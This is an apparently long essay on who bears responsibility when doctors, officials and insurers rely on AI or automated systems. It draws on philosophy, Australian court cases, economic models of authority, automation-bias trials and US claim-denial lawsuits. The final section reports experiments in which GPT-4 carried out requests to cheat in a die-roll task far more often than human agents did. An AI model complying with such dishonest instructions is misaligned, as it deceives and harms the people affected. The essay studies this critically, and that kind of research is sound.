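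Köhler reaches the same verdict on the bank robbery without calling the machine a collaborator. He compares it to a police dog, a simple agent that people use as an instrument. Trainers must prepare a dog properly for its job and warn buyers of the risks, and handlers must keep it away from bystanders. Makers and users of AI have similar but stricter duties, because they have more control over a program than over a dog. Unpredictability does not excuse them, since it is reckless to send out an armed robot knowing that nobody can predict what it will do. Köhler accepts that sometimes neither maker nor user will be to blame, for instance because the risk was very low.

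The comparison with a police dog and its handler works well for a system that carries out orders but less well for one that gives advice, because the handler decides whom to arrest without advice from the dog. A doctor who uses an instrument normally supplies both the purpose and the judgement, whereas the prescribing system supplies some of the judgement.

### One agent made of two

Perhaps the doctor and the system form a single agent, which chose the amoxicillin as a company might choose a supplier. Some philosophers have argued that such a hybrid could be responsible, with the machine bearing part of the responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) reject this in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, arguing that a machine cannot be even partly responsible if it cannot be a moral agent. Contributing to a decision does not make a machine partly to blame if it cannot be blamed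 at all. Whether a machine could ever be a moral agent is a separate dispute.

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, is more willing to blame the group. He thinks a body such as Britain's National Health Service can be culpable for a disaster even when each employee's share of the blame is small, because it can understand moral matters through its members. If AI agents replace some of those members, the people who remain can still give the group that understanding. But the group is culpable for a particular action only if people played an appropriate role in bringing it about.

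On this view, the clinic might not be culpable for the prescription if the system sent it by itself, so the clinic could reduce its culpability by removing its doctors from more decisions. Storrs-Fox sees this danger and wants regulators to require people in the right places. A simpler reply is that people at the clinic decided to let the system act alone, and the clinic can be culpable for that decision.

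A machine could also be part of the doctor rather than her partner. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person extended by a device, such as a taxi driver who navigates expertly with an app and hardly at all without it, from a group consisting of a person and a machine. The device has no independence, so the extended person is not collaborating with anybody, and whatever she does with it is her own act. The device can still affect how responsible she is, by strengthening or weakening her ability to weigh reasons and act on them. The paper also describes an athlete with ADHD who used to lash out at teammates but stays calm once a smartwatch warns him of rising anxiety. This raises the question of whether he deserves less credit now that staying calm takes less effort. The model suits a system that reminds the doctor to ask about allergies,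 but not one that sends prescriptions in her absence.

### When everyone is fully responsible

Harm sometimes results from many small acts that are each harmless on their own. For example, a clerk scans a letter without typing out its contents, a developer leaves scanned pages for a later version, and a doctor relies on the main record. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes treating every agent who helped cause such an outcome as "equally and maximally responsible" by default, whatever they intended. An agent can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved, and the rule can also take account of how easily each agent could have prevented the harm.

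He illustrates this with two Dutch Supreme Court cases. In 1948, the court held each of three cyclists entirely responsible for riding abreast when the law allowed only two to do so, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others where only three were allowed. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the others could not easily have moved.

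A doctor who could have opened the letter or asked the patient about allergies shares responsibility for the outcome, as does a maker who could have warned clinics about scanned pages. A doctor with ten seconds for each order is less responsible, because he had little chance to check.

Holding people fully responsible for something they never intended may seem unfair. Floridi answers that some cases are simply tragic, and that in the others people know the rule beforehand and can restrain one another. He says the aim is to prevent harm, not to punish. His proposal therefore works better as a way to give everyone a reason to check than as a measure of what each person deserves. But he admits that cautious people may end up doing most of the checking, and that a young employee risks more by objecting than a successful executive does.

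The example of the cyclists also shows that shares of responsibility don't have to add up to 100 per cent. As with the senior doctor and her trainee, the people responsible split the compensation but not the blame. If the maker secretly switched off the allergy check, the doctor is less to blame because she could not have known. If lightning had disabled it, her blame would be reduced just as much, although nobody would have taken over any of her share.

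*Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022) describes a harder case. An AI "digital tumor board" recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy, although the patient's health makes surgery risky, and the patient is badly harmed. The clinician may have disagreed but followed the recommendation because the system had always been right before. Bleher and Braun ask whether it is fair to hold only her accountable. The system's record counts in her favour because it gave her good reason to trust the system in general. But it was much weaker evidence about a patient in unusual health, and if the patient's health was why she disagreed, she should have pursued the doubt.

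### Facts for the machine, values for the doctor

A popular way to share decisions is to have the machine settle the facts, such as what is wrong with the patient, and the professional settle what matters. Leaving the facts to the machine looks increasingly reasonable. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports a study in which OpenAI's o3, now an old model, ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases. A group of 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302 cases.

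In October 2026, two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, defended a careful version of the division in a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks and will take on more of them. But choosing tests, treatments and follow-up has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks this patient should run. Trials and guidelines reflect the people studied, and real patients often have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or goals the trial did not measure. They argue that departing from the textbook answer is often good medicine, and that someone must be accountable for it.

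Parsons and Rodman think that only a clinician can do this, and only if she still reasons about the decision and "holds a stake in its outcome". Someone who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

A professional can meet one of Parsons and Rodman's two conditions without meeting the other. A doctor who approves a hundred unread orders has a stake in all of them but hasn't reasoned about any. A stake can also distort her reasoning, since a doctor who fears a complaint may order a scan that protects her more than her patient. The patient also has a larger stake than either the doctor or the machine. Parsons and Rodman's claim that a decision needs someone who will answer for it is more convincing than their suggestion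 that having to answer makes the decision better, which is a claim about behaviour that would need evidence.

### What "treat" assumes at 20 per cent

The division also leaks, because an apparently factual output can contain a choice about values. Suppose a system puts a patient's chance of bacterial pneumonia at 20 per cent. Let B be the benefit of giving an antibiotic to someone who has the disease, and H the harm of giving it to someone who doesn't, measured on the same scale. If p is the chance of disease, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is greater whenever p is above this threshold:

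p* = H / (H + B)

| Benefit of treating a sick person | Threshold | Patient at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the harm of treating a healthy one | 10% | Treat |
| Three times the harm | 25% | Do not treat |
| Equal to the harm | 50% | Do not treat |

Of a hundred such patients, 20 have pneumonia and 80 do not. If the benefit of treating a patient with pneumonia is nine times the harm of treating one without it, treating all hundred brings 180 units of benefit and 80 of harm. If the benefit and harm are equal, it brings 20 units of benefit and 80 of harm. The 20 per cent estimate may be accurate in both cases.

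Benefit and harm balance at 20 per cent when B is four times H. A recommendation to treat is therefore based on an assumed ratio above four, and a recommendation not to treat on one below four. If the system displays only the recommendation, the doctor cannot see the assumption and may mistake the output for a finding about the patient's lungs.

The ratio depends partly on further facts, such as how often the drug causes a rash, but also on how much the patient minds a rash and on whose harm counts. Suppose B is nine and H is one when only the patient counts. Suppose also that the drug spreads resistant bacteria, which adds two units of harm to other people whether or not the patient has pneumonia. Counting that harm raises H to three, lowers B to seven, and raises the threshold from 10 to 30 per cent, so the patient at 20 per cent no longer gets the drug. For the man with the allergy, B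 was negative because amoxicillin would have harmed him even if he had pneumonia, so no probability of pneumonia could have justified giving it to him.

The formula leaves out options such as ordering an X-ray or waiting two days. Adding them would require more value judgements, for example about how much an anxious weekend matters.

A system that displays the probability and leaves the rest to the doctor is a clear improvement, but it still contains some of its developers' value judgments. In *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024), a model labels a mole "potentially cancerous". The label does not determine whether to remove the mole, watch it or leave it alone. But Zeiser points out that developers have already had to choose what to detect, how to collect and sort the data, and whether the output should meet some standard of fairness. He cites a study of commercial software that classifies faces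 by gender. The software made most of its mistakes on women with darker skin, largely because its training images were unrepresentative.

A person who receives an estimate from a machine must still decide whether to rely on it, even if it looks accurate. The philosopher Dina Babushkina imagines someone who must decide whether to take home an animal she cannot see. A system with a high reported success rate estimates from a photograph how likely the animal is to be a dog rather than a wolf. She does not know that every wolf in the system's training pictures stood in snow, and that the system is really detecting snow. How much she should check before letting the animal near her family depends on how much harm a mistake could do, which the success rate does not measure.

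### Control without authorship

The doctor who sees "treat" can still refuse, so in one sense she controls the decision. But someone else may have set the 10 per cent threshold, which implies that a missed pneumonia is nine times as bad as a needless course of antibiotics. Zeiser argues that a decision belongs to a person only if it reflects her own value judgements. His example is Susan, a recruiter who wants specialist skills and a balanced team and is wary of workaholics. If she follows a machine's ranking of candidates without understanding which qualities determined it, the choice is less hers, even if the ranking contains no errors and happens to match her values. She needs either enough insight into the values built into the system to endorse them or the means to replace them with her own.

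Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, thinks this is not enough. In his example, a firm buys a hiring tool that predicts who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override it and would defend the label if asked, but nobody at the firm decided that this was the right thing to look for in this job. Walton, an independent researcher who also runs an AI company, calls the aims and standards behind a decision its evaluative frame. In his view, authoring the frame means confronting the choice and making it, and being willing to defend it later doesn't count.

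He contrasts the recruiter with a physician who uses AI to draft her notes. Her profession set the standards for a good record, she adopted them when she joined it, and she checks each draft against what happened in the consultation before signing. On his account, someone has to exercise judgement about the system's purpose, the standards for its output, the checking, the acceptance of each result and the final version. The first two can be settled once, by people far from the patient, but the other three come up in every case.

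Walton directs this partly at meaningful human control, the requirement that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it. He argues that the hiring tool could meet both conditions even though nobody had considered its aims. A defender can reply that a tool with a poor definition of merit does not respond to the *relevant* reasons, so it fails the first condition. Walton answers that a frame can be sound and still have no author. His example is software that sorts support requests by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition nobody disputes.

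That answer establishes a distinction, but the example suggests that the distinction often matters little. A sensible sorting rule can lack an author without making anyone worse off, at least until a request comes in that it does not fit. Authorship matters more for the antibiotic threshold, because reasonable people would choose different thresholds and a patient may want to know why the clinic uses this one.

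Walton's distinction between adopting a standard and buying one is also less sharp than he suggests. Few young physicians consider each of their profession's standards when they join. A clinic whose doctors spend half an hour discussing a vendor's threshold and decide to keep it has arguably done more to make it their own. This supports his main point that somebody has to consider the choice, but it makes that requirement much easier to meet. It also suggests a better way to divide responsibility than between doctor and machine, in which those who set the threshold answer for it and the doctor answers for applying it to this man.

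### What a system would have to disclose

To author the values in a recommendation, its users need to find them first. For the antibiotic system, the maker would have to disclose at least the following:

1. What the system predicts. "Bacterial pneumonia" and "what other doctors would prescribe" are different targets.
2. The probability for this patient, and how accurate such estimates have been for similar people.
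3. The threshold for recommending treatment.
4. Whose benefits and harms the threshold takes into account.
5. Which parts of the record the system did not read.

Anyone can work out the values behind a threshold from the threshold itself. If p* is the threshold probability, the ratio of benefit to harm is (1 − p*) / p*, so a threshold of 10 per cent implies a ratio of nine and a threshold of 5 per cent a ratio of 19. A screen could put this in words: "20 per cent chance of pneumonia; treatment recommended above 10 per cent, on the judgement that a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless course of treatment." A doctor who disagrees with the recommendation could then see both the estimate and the value judgement behind it.

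Some systems have no such number to disclose. Zeiser describes a model that recommends breast cancer treatments by predicting from earlier cases what physicians would choose. Its recommendations reflect the values of many doctors, but it does not record those values. Tools that explain a model's output help only a little. A heat map can highlight the part of a scan that most affected the result, but the user still has to judge whether it was reasonable to rely on that part.

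Disclosing a system's values also doesn't let anyone change them. Zeiser discusses a proposal by the ethicist Rosalind McDougall for medical AI that adjusts to each patient's priorities. In the antibiotic case, a patient who dreads side effects could have a higher threshold than one who dreads going to hospital. Resistance is different because it also affects people other than the patient and his doctor. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people share a responsibility to examine and debate the norms that govern AI, and that this does not cancel anyone's individual responsibility. A natural subject for that debate is how heavily a prescribing system should weigh the interests of strangers.

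Buddeberg also says that a person supervising an AI system must be able to understand its proposals and know how it works, give due weight to the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time for a proper review. A doctor with ten seconds for each order could not weigh all five disclosures. She would not need to if the clinic checked four of them when it bought the system and after every update: what the system predicts, how accurate its estimates are, where the threshold lies and whose interests it counts. She could then concentrate on the patient's probability and on whether he was an exception. The screen would still have to show, with every order, which parts of the record the system had not read. In the amoxicillin case, a warning that the system had not read one scanned letter would have been more useful than all the other disclosures.

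## When approving a machine's output counts as deciding

People usually take a signature to mean that somebody considered the document above it. In December 2014, Ian Celantano, an official in the Hobart office of the Australian Taxation Office, sent a letter he had not read. The Federal Court later had to determine whether he had made the decision it announced.

### The letter nobody read

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. He owed A$1,156,788, including about $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to waive the interest. Celantano handled the request for the office and spoke to both men. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest, but Pintarich may well have understood that one payment would settle everything.

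Celantano then keyed some details into one of the office's hundreds of template letters. A computer generated the text, and the letter went out in the name of a Deputy Commissioner. In it, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115, which included estimated interest, by the end of January. Anyone reading it would have thought the office was waiving about $318,000. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed money and paid on time. The office later told him it had sent the letter in error and he still owed most of the interest.

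In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges found for the tax office. They accepted that Pintarich had read the letter in its natural sense, but held that a decision to waive interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had performed the act without reaching the conclusion, and had even believed, wrongly, that he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges conceded that the result might seem unfair and that it made official letters less reliable, but they thought such mix-ups were unlikely to happen often.

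The third judge, Justice Kerr, disagreed. He thought the keyed-in letter was no different from a dictated letter that came back with a mistake and that Celantano signed without checking. An official could not disown either letter by saying he had meant something else. A court's order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended. Kerr would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but Celantano was doing his job. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

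The majority seem right that Celantano never judged whether Pintarich deserved a waiver. Kerr is more persuasive about who should bear the consequences. The office could have read its own letter in a minute, but Pintarich could not have found out what an official was thinking. Neither could the bank, which, as Kerr pointed out, might not have made the loan without the letter.

A claim based on contract, or on Pintarich's reliance on the letter, might have bound the tax office to the letter even though Celantano had not considered the interest. The judges raised this possibility at the hearing but refused to let Pintarich add the claim so late, because the tax office might have brought different evidence against it. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. A senior tax official told senators that the office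 would take steps to make its automatic letters reliable.

### What has changed in Australian law

If a decision requires a mental process, a public body can also use the lack of one to avoid review. Australia's online safety regulator tried something close to this in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), a case in the Federal Court of Australia. Celine Baumgarten had criticised a teacher in a post on X. An official at the regulator concluded that the post did not meet the legal threshold for a removal notice, but still asked X to take it down, using the company's portal for legal requests and citing the Online Safety Act. X blocked the post in Australia. When Baumgarten asked a tribunal to review the decision, the regulator replied that there was nothing to review because its official had only meant to make an informal request.

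The court held that the official's belief about what she was doing did not settle the matter. The tribunal could also consider the portal she had chosen, the words she had used and how X had understood them. Boughey (2026), in *The Government is not the same as us*, thinks this may stop agencies from arguing that an automated output is not a decision because nobody thought about it. Her inference is plausible but goes further than the court did. The official in this case had made up her mind to send something, and the judges said they did not need to discuss decisions made without human thought. They also found nothing directly inconsistent with their view in the Pintarich majority's statement of its test. Boughey herself thinks Pintarich might still lose.

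Parliament has addressed automated decisions more directly. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, cite a count, as of 2024, of 46 provisions that let a computer make administrative decisions. They were commenting on a bill to change the scheme that funds support for disabled Australians, which would let the agency's chief executive arrange for a program to exercise discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind. They knew of no precedent for this in Australian law. Only the chief executive could personally replace the program's output with a better decision, so the staff who dealt with claimants could not correct it.

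The government described these provisions more modestly. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), they cover "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims, with appropriate oversight. It also describes an amendment that requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists no further change to the automation provisions. The bill became law on 20 August 2026, as Weisenberger (2026) notes in *Robodebt encore?*, though parts of it were still not in force in October. In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a rival bill. It would generally ban automating discretionary judgements,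 with exceptions, according to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026).

A statute that makes a program's output legally effective removes the doubt that led Pintarich to lose his case, but it does not mean that anyone considered the claim.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) model how one person can have the right to decide (formal authority) while another has effective control over what is decided (real authority). They wrote about bosses and subordinates, but the same reasoning applies to a professional and a machine.

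Suppose a professional has to choose among many options, some of them bad enough that she would never pick one blindly. With probability E, her own checking reveals the best option and she takes it. Otherwise she accepts whatever the machine proposes. It has an answer with probability e, and a is the chance that its preferred option is also the one she would have preferred. The right option brings a benefit of 1, while a wrong option or none at all brings 0. Checking costs her E²/2, so each extra bit of certainty costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is:

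E + (1 − E)ae − E²/2

Checking only helps when relying on the machine would have failed, so a little more checking gains her 1 − ae for each unit of E. The cost of that extra unit is E. She does best where the two are equal:

E = 1 − ae

The machine has real authority when she has not found the answer herself and it has one, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. The table shows what happens as the machine improves when a is 0.9.

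| | Machine has an answer half the time (e = 0.5) | Machine nearly always has an answer (e = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| She finds the best option herself (E) | 55% | 14.5% |
| The machine's option goes through unchecked | 23% | 81% |
| That option is wrong | 2% | 8% |
| Nobody has an answer | 23% | 4% |
| All failures | 25% | 12% |

Failures fall by half as she checks less, so her clients are better off on average, and she is not being lazy. But her unchecked approvals now account for about two thirds of the failures, up from less than a tenth. Her formal authority has not changed, and she still signs everything.

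Aghion and Tirole also found that overload and urgency give subordinates more real authority. In this version of the model, doubling the cost of checking lowers the best E from 14.5 to about 7 per cent. An employer who gives a doctor twice as many orders to approve therefore changes who decides, even if nobody's job description changes.

The most dangerous simplification, at least for medicine, is that a wrong option does no more damage than having no option. Amoxicillin put the man with the penicillin allergy in intensive care. If a wrong option does harm h, the best level of checking becomes:

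E = 1 − e[a − (1 − a)h]

With the better machine, if the harm is five times the benefit, she should find the answer herself 62 per cent of the time instead of 14.5 per cent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, an unchecked approval has no net benefit on average, and she should check everything. A single policy would therefore not suit both antibiotics and moisturisers.

The model also assumes that she knows how good the machine is, recognises the right option once she checks, and cares about the result as much as her client does. It assumes that her checking is independent of the machine, although in practice both may rely on the same incomplete record. It also assumes that the machine gives no answer when it has no good one, but language models often answer anyway.

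In Aghion and Tirole's original theory, subordinates put in less effort if their boss is likely to overrule them, which gives the boss a reason to interfere less. This reason does not carry over to software, which performs the same whether or not a professional is likely to overrule it.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the model, a person chooses rationally how much to check. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or despite better evidence. Experiments can measure it by giving people advice that the researchers know is wrong.

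For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of their cases had planted errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

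Training had clearly not made these doctors immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether training had helped at all. It also had no group working without AI, so it measured the effect of bad advice relative to good advice rather than to no advice.

An earlier trial fills part of that gap. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Their accuracy without AI was 73 per cent. Predictions from an ordinary model raised it by about 3 points, and those from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. Some clinicians also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the model. These should have exposed the biased model, since they sometimes highlighted areas irrelevant to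 the diagnosis. Yet accuracy with the biased model was only about 2 points higher among clinicians who saw the maps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Experience seems to protect people from a machine's errors more than explanations do, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

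It may also matter whether people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before seeing an AI's estimate. They gave up a correct first estimate for a wrong one from the AI in 7 per cent of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The figure may be low because the experts made their own estimates first, but the task and the measure differ too much from those in the other studies to be sure.

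All of these studies were exercises in which no patient's care depended on the result, and doctors might take more care when it does. On the other hand, Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the flawed group's cases, and a clinic would probably not keep a system that was wrong so often. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts less checking as the machine gets better, so doctors may be least likely to catch an error from a system that is rarely wrong.

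The doctors in these trials still made decisions. They had read the cases, could have chosen another diagnosis and sometimes did. A person who weighs bad advice and accepts it has still decided, though badly.

### Denials by the batch

Health insurers in the United States have faced accusations that their doctors did not decide claims at all. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, described a computer system that compared claims for certain tests and procedures with a list of diagnoses for which the insurer Cigna would pay. Claims that did not match went to one of the company's doctors, who could reject them on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

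Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said signing off on a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests, the software was simple sorting technology and not AI, and the review took place after treatment, so no patient went without care. The last point is fair, but a patient who has already had the test may still have to pay for it. Whether the software counts as AI does not affect whether the doctor decided anything, because the same question would arise if the list were on paper.

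Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed. The patients' insurance plans said a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge did not accept Cigna's reading that this allowed an algorithm to decide.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, also from 2023, concerns a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors, and that more than 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth replies that the tool only helps to plan care and that its medical directors make the coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but allowed the claims for breach of contract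 and bad faith to proceed. Neither judge ruled on whether the allegations were true. The reversal figure may also overstate how often denials were wrong, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have the best cases.

UnitedHealth says its doctors decide each case, which can be checked against evidence. Cigna's reply is closer to a defence of deciding by rule, which can be reasonable for cheap tests. A doctor might spend an afternoon reading the research and conclude that a vitamin D test is worth paying for only in patients with certain conditions. She would then have made a real decision about a rule. Clicking to approve each denial afterwards would add nothing to that decision, and the honest course would be to tell patients that their claim was refused under a rule and that a person would consider exceptions.

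A California law in force since January 2025 allows only licensed doctors and other qualified health professionals to deny insurance coverage on grounds of medical necessity. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement. These laws will change little if insurers treat clicking "approve" as a review.

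### What an approval needs

An approval is a decision about a case only if the facts of the case could have changed it. If the system had made an error that a competent colleague would notice, the approver must have had a real chance of noticing and stopping it. This is close to Fischer and Ravizza's idea that a person controls an action when it comes from a process that can respond to reasons.

A professional needs time to review a machine's output if her approval is to count as a decision. In 1.2 seconds, a doctor cannot read a patient's name and diagnosis, let alone consider whether the case is an exception. The time needed varies by task, but an employer can find a minimum by timing someone who does the review properly. If the workload allows less time than that, the approvals cannot all be decisions.

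For an approval to count as a decision, the professional needs information that does not come from the machine. A doctor who sees only "amoxicillin, 500 mg" can check whether the dose is normal but not whether the drug suits the patient. For that, she has to be able to open the patient's record or, better, ask him. A summary written by the same system is a poor substitute, since it will omit whatever the system failed to read.

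Competence matters because reviewers cannot use information they cannot interpret. The mammography experiment suggests that it matters a lot, and that reviewers need more of it than it might seem. To judge a proposal, they must know the field well enough to reach their own answer and know where the system tends to fail. Brennan and colleagues therefore want the disability agency to train its staff in the technology they review as well as in the law. Long reliance on a system may also weaken the skill needed to supervise it.

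Finally, she must be free to refuse, unlike the assessors in Australia's aged-care system. They collect information about an older person, and a tool then classifies how much support that person may have. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors could not override the tool, even when people whose health had worsened were assigned less support than before. The government had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate passed a bill to make such tools support the assessors' judgement instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews published the article.

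The disability scheme planned something similar. According to Brennan and colleagues, staff would interview each person with the help of a tool but could not amend the funding plan it generated, only request a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said the system was not automated, because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues answer that a person's involvement makes a system less automated only if she has real power over the outcome. That seems right, since the assessors would use genuine judgement in choosing what to enter but would have no say in what funding plan should follow.

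A formal right to refuse is not enough either. A doctor who may refuse any order, but must write a page of justification each time and explain her refusal rate to a manager every month, will refuse only when she is very sure. The burden of refusing should be roughly proportional to the harm of approving wrongly.

Applied to the cases above, the four conditions give different results:

| Who approved | Time | Independent information | Competence | Freedom to refuse |
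|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celantano, with the tax letter | Yes | Yes, his own notes | Yes | Yes |
| A Cigna doctor, with a batch of claims | No | No, the files stayed shut | Probably | On paper |
| An aged-care assessor | Probably | Yes, from the assessment | Yes | No |
| A doctor in the Pakistani trial | Yes | Yes, the written case | Yes | Yes |

Unlike the doctors in the trial, Celantano made no decision about the interest, although he had everything they had, because he did not look at the letter. The four conditions therefore make a decision possible but do not guarantee one, since the approver must still consider what she is approving. Whether she could have made a decision affects who is at fault. Celantano could have read his letter, whereas the aged-care assessor could do nothing about the tool's result.

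People in authority have always signed things they have not read, but that does not show this standard is too strict. When a British minister leaves an application to an official, the official has considered it. If a system replaces the official and the minister still signs without reading it, nobody has considered the application. The same is true when a clinic has software draft its prescriptions and gives the doctor ten seconds to approve each one.

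When a doctor approves a hundred of a system's orders in a row, it is hard to tell from the outside whether she checked them and found them correct or clicked through without reading. If the system makes a serious error in one of every 200 orders on average, a run of 100 has about a 61 per cent chance of containing none, so even a perfect reviewer would usually have refused nothing. Time logs can show that a review was too short for the doctor to have checked the order, but not that a longer review was careful. A clinic could learn more by occasionally inserting an order that it knows to be wrong, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching the pharmacy, and counting how many its doctors catch.

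Public bodies have a further reason to check whether officials who approve a machine's output are really deciding. Brennan and colleagues quote the New South Wales Ombudsman, who warned in 2021 that results will be unlawful if officials do not in practice exercise the discretion a statute gives them. On that view, an official's signature alone would not make a result lawful.

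## How delegating changes the professional's honesty and skill

A professional who delegates decisions to a machine may ask it to do dishonest things she would not do herself, and she may get worse at the work she no longer does. Experiments give fairly strong support to the worry about honesty, at least for members of the public. The evidence on skill is mixed and comes largely from one medical procedure.

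### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments on what people do when a machine can be dishonest on their behalf. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

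In several of the experiments, participants watched a die roll on a screen, reported the number and received that many US cents. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, for which honest reports earned a total of 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

In one experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had to let a simple program do it. Those who delegated got one of three ways to instruct the program, and their honesty depended heavily on which one they got:

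| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Enter each number | About 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Choose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A program pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

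In another experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they cheated at much the same rates as people who had no choice.

The drop from 50 per cent to the lowest figure probably exaggerates how much the dial increased cheating. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people who turned it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random turning would also have put only about 14 per cent of people at the "maximize profit" end, and at least twice as many chose it, so the dial did increase cheating.

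### Why vague instructions make cheating easier

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of looking dishonest to oneself or to others. Someone who writes rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six when the die shows a one. Someone who turns a dial towards profit only sets a goal and leaves the program to produce the false reports, so she can tell herself that she never asked for them.

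In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, Zoe Rahwan compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how it is done. Her co-author Nils Köbis describes follow-up work, led by Neele Engelmann, that helps to rule out the possibility that people chose "maximize profit" because they didn't realise what the program would do. Explaining the program did not make people more honest, but they misused the setting less when it was labelled "maximize cheating".

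A quarter of people cheated even when they had to spell out the lie for the machine, five times the share among those who reported the rolls themselves. Vague instructions cannot explain this result, which the researchers had not expected. Rahwan suggests that acting through a machine itself creates distance, much as sending a drone to shoplift might feel different from walking into the shop.

Clinics give software both explicit rules and general goals. If a clinic wants its billing software to record twenty-minute consultations as forty-minute ones, somebody has to write that down, and a colleague may object. If it asks the software to maximise revenue instead, nobody has to write anything shameful. A doctor who tells an agent to clear the day's approvals by five o'clock is also making a reasonable request, and can avoid thinking about how the agent will do it.

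### What delegates do with a dishonest request

In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in their own words, for a human agent and for a machine. They then gave the instructions to 975 other people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer wanted, and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Humans and GPT-4 both followed nearly all the honest instructions, but GPT-4 complied far more often with requests to cheat as much as possible. In the die-roll task, it complied 93 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the human agents.

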